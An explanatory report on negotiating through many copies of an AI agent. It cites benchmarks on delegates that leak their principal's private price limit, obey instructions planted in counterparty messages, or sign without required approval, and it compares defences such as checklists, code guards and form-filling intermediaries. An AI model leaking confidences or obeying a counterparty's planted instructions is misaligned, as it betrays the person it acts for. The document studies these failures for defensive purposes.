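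If the discounts follow a normal distribution and the conversations are independent, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. That is 4.6 percentage points, so the second customer can expect a discount of 12.6%. With two tries the customer would gain 1.7 points on average, and with a hundred, 7.5, so most of the gain from a hundred tries comes from the first ten.

A fixed price cap, which for a seller is the lowest price a copy may accept, limits how much the owner can lose to repeated enquiries. If software blocks any discount above 10%, a customer who asks ten times can't get more than that, but will get the full 10% about 95% of the time, compared with 25% for a single enquiry. Customers who keep asking will nearly always reach the cap, so it should be a price the owner would accept on every sale.

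Parallel conversations benefit the side that decides which one becomes a contract. When the workshop buys hinges, its signing process picks the lowest offer, so a supplier that writes under five names mostly competes with itself. But when the workshop sells cabinets or handles refund requests, any conversation can end in an agreement, and the customer chooses which one to accept.

Repeated conversations can also expose the cap itself. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduced SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of simulated negotiations over things like refunds, bills and used goods, in which an AI agent acts for a person who has given it a private limit. Across 17 open-weight models, agents told the counterparty this limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. Gemma-4-31B, one of the more careful models, did so in 6%. At that rate, there is a 46% chance that at least one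 of ten independent conversations would reveal the limit. Since all the workshop's copies have the same cap, a counterparty that learns it from one copy can use it against the others.

To measure how much a leak worsens an agent's result, Liu added a sentence stating the agent's limit to the first message sent by each of two models. The benchmark scores a deal exactly at the limit as 0 and the best result a faithful agent could reach as 1. Among negotiations that ended in a deal both with and without the added sentence, and in which the agent had not revealed the limit on its own, the score fell by about 0.3. The scripted counterparty exploited every leak as fully as it could, which current AI counterparties often fail to do.

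### How much repeated runs differ

Long simulations show large differences between runs of the same model. In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), 15 models each ran an export shop ten times in the same simulated world, starting with $80,000 each time. Differences between runs of the same model accounted for 35.2% of the variation in final net worth, and differences between models accounted for the rest. GPT-5.5 finished with an average of $117,481 and a standard deviation of $18,816. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average, $188,488, but its standard deviation was $66,641 and one of its ten runs lost money.

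The 35.2% depends on which models took part, and would have been higher for models with more similar averages. Net worth also varies more than a single price would, because a small difference in an early decision changes the money and stock available later. The workshop shouldn't expect discounts on a cabinet to vary this much.

Pan and colleagues also tested selection partway through a run. In one trial with Qwen 3.8 Max, they branched the simulation into several continuations, kept the best two every five days and branched again. The shop finished with $108,878, compared with $93,268 for the best of six complete runs that used the same number of simulated days. Selecting every day did no better than the complete runs, apparently because one day was too short to show which decisions would turn out well. Although a customer can't duplicate a conversation with the workshop, they can drop conversations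 that start badly and put more effort into the rest.

Anthropic's Project Deal is closer to the workshop's situation because it involved real belongings. Delegates for the same 69 people traded in four simultaneous markets. In two of these markets, every delegate ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Comparing prices between those two would show how much prices vary when the model and instructions stay the same, though each price would also depend on what the other delegates did.

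The price gaps that Anthropic highlights are between different models. In the other two markets, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus. Opus sold 44 items in one of these markets that Haiku sold in the other, and got $3.64 more per item on average. That difference comes from using a better model, so it doesn't measure variation between copies of the same model.

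The spread around that average is more relevant. With 44 items, the reported p-value of 0.011 implies that the price difference had a standard deviation of about $9 across items, in markets where the median price was $12. Some of that spread comes from the buyers' models and from competing bids, and the better model may have helped more with some items than with others. Variation between copies therefore probably accounts for less than the full $9, but it could still be substantial.

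AI counterparties don't yet seem very good at exploiting repeat contact. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year and bargain with suppliers for stock. Each honest supplier had a hidden lowest price for a product that didn't change between orders, so a buyer could start each new negotiation at or below the best price it had already won. Across 8,647 repeat purchases from honest suppliers, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of pushing prices down over the year. The models had to keep their own records of past deals, because the benchmark didn't show them again.

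### Messages that mislead every copy

Copies of a model can behave very similarly. In *The Same Dice*, a 2026 experiment from the small independent website Artificial Wasteland, 40 fresh copies of one Claude model were each asked for a number from 1 to 100, and all 40 answered 37. When asked to pick a number that few other copies would choose, 18 of the 40 picked 60 because they had derived it from the same session identifier. Copies that each had a private random token spread their choices about as well as dice would. Picking a number is much simpler than negotiating, but the result suggests that a counterparty who finds a message that works on one copy can often expect it to work on others.

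A habit that all the copies share may be enough to give a counterparty an advantage. In one Project Deal exchange, the seller's delegate asked $75 for a folding bike, the buyer's delegate offered $55, and they settled on $65. One exchange doesn't establish a habit, but if every copy of a seller's delegate split the difference, a buyer who knew this could open at $35 and pay $55. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns more generally that quirks harmless in one agent might compound across many.

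A counterparty could also persuade a copy to exceed its limits. Fan and colleagues worried that an eloquent buyer could talk an AI supplier into selling below its own lowest price, which would make their benchmark a test of manipulation. They therefore had a fixed program decide every price, concession and acceptance, and used a language model only to write the supplier's messages. A sale goes through only if its price is within 0.005 yuan of the program's current quote. Because this was a design precaution, it doesn't show how often such persuasion would succeed.

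SovereignNegotiation-Bench reports compliance rates for one form of manipulation, in which the counterparty's message contains an instruction to reveal private details or accept the offer. The 17 models complied in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that included such an instruction. These instructions raised the share of negotiations with a breach of duty by 16 percentage points compared with a cooperative counterparty. False deadlines, invented legal limits and pretexts for requesting private information raised it by 0 to 4 points.

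Liu also ran two of the models three times each, with different random seeds. Gemma-4-E4B complied in 19%, 19% and 22% of cases, and Qwen3.5-9B in 57%, 46% and 47%. The rates are fairly steady, but we can't tell from them whether the same messages worked each time.

How much a vote would help depends on whether the copies fall for the same messages. If each of five copies independently has a 19% chance of falling for a message, the message misleads a majority 5% of the time and all five only 0.02% of the time. If the same 19% of messages mislead every copy, neither a majority rule nor a unanimity rule gives any protection. If each copy's chance of being misled is 57%, a majority vote of five independent copies would do worse than a single copy, because the majority would be misled 63% of the time.

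The average rate may also understate the danger, because a manipulative counterparty can keep using whichever message works, while cases that confuse the copies by accident come up only as often as they occur in ordinary business. However, the models in this benchmark were open-weight, mostly small, and ran with little or no reasoning. The strongest current models may resist such messages better.

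### Defences and what they cost

Liu tested three defences on Qwen3.5-9B. The first was a checklist of duties for the agent to go through before every action, with a warning not to trust instructions in the counterparty's messages. The second was a longer and stricter set of loyalty instructions from another benchmark, PrincipalBench. The third was a code guard, ordinary software that checks binding steps such as accepting an offer. A negotiation counts as a success if it has the right outcome and the agent stayed within its limit and its authority and kept its principal's confidences.

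| Defence | Deals reached | Acted without required approval | Revealed private information | Obeyed planted instruction | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 12% | 54% | 57% | 30% |
| Checklist | 55% | 8% | 49% | 20% | 30% |
| Strict loyalty instructions | 26% | 3% | 35% | 10% | 23% |
| Code guard | 54% | 2% | 57% | 35% | 33% |

The strict instructions were the most effective at stopping the agent from obeying planted instructions, but they also cut the number of deals by more than half and lowered the success rate. With the checklist, the agent lost few deals, but its success rate didn't improve. The code guard prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements but didn't stop leaks, because it doesn't check messages. Without any defence, the rate of obedience to planted instructions ranged from 46% to 57% across seeds, so the guard's drop to 35% is weaker evidence of an improvement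 than the checklist's drop to 20%.

Telling copies to bargain hard is probably not much of a defence either. In Project Deal, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for sellers' higher asking prices. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which employees' delegates traded books, reran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again mattered more than the instructions.

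The workshop could instead let a program set the discount from the size of the order and the payment date, much as the program in E-Commerce Bench sets suppliers' prices. Ten enquiries would then get the same discount as one. But a copy couldn't offer another 2% to a customer willing to take a scratched cabinet, unless the owner had thought of that case beforehand.

An owner who wants copies to keep some freedom can use a memory shared across threads, like the workshop's record of hinge offers, to stop customers from starting afresh. A copy answering a returning customer looks up that customer's existing offer and continues from there. But copies may reveal what they see in the memory, and if it contains the counterparty's own words, a misleading message from one thread can reach every copy. The memory should therefore store only fields such as the customer, product, price and expiry date.

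A limit on repeat contacts is simpler. Allowing two conversations instead of ten cuts the expected gain in the cabinet example from 4.6 points to 1.7. If each conversation has a 6% chance of a leak, it also lowers the chance of at least one leak from 46% to 12%. But the limit would turn away an honest customer with a third question. Keeping a quote open and unchanged for 30 days would do less harm. Both the memory and the limit fail if the workshop can't recognise a customer who writes under several names, so it might require a verified business account for larger discounts.

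Voters need a different kind of protection, because a cap doesn't stop them from approving a bad deal below it. The workshop can keep the counterparty's own text, including any persuasive paragraph or planted instruction, away from them. One copy, with no vote and no power to sign, reads the offer and fills in a form with the price, quantity, delivery date and penalties. A program checks that the form contains only numbers, dates and choices from a fixed list before passing it to the voters.

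The copy that fills in the form still reads the original, and if a message leads it to enter the wrong price, all five voters will judge the wrong deal. Before the vote, a program can check that each number on the form appears in the offer, but not that it is on the right line. The form may also have no line for a term such as clause 9 in the hinge contract. If a passage doesn't fit, the form should give only its location, so that the owner or a lawyer can read the original. No one appears to have tested this arrangement on votes about deals.
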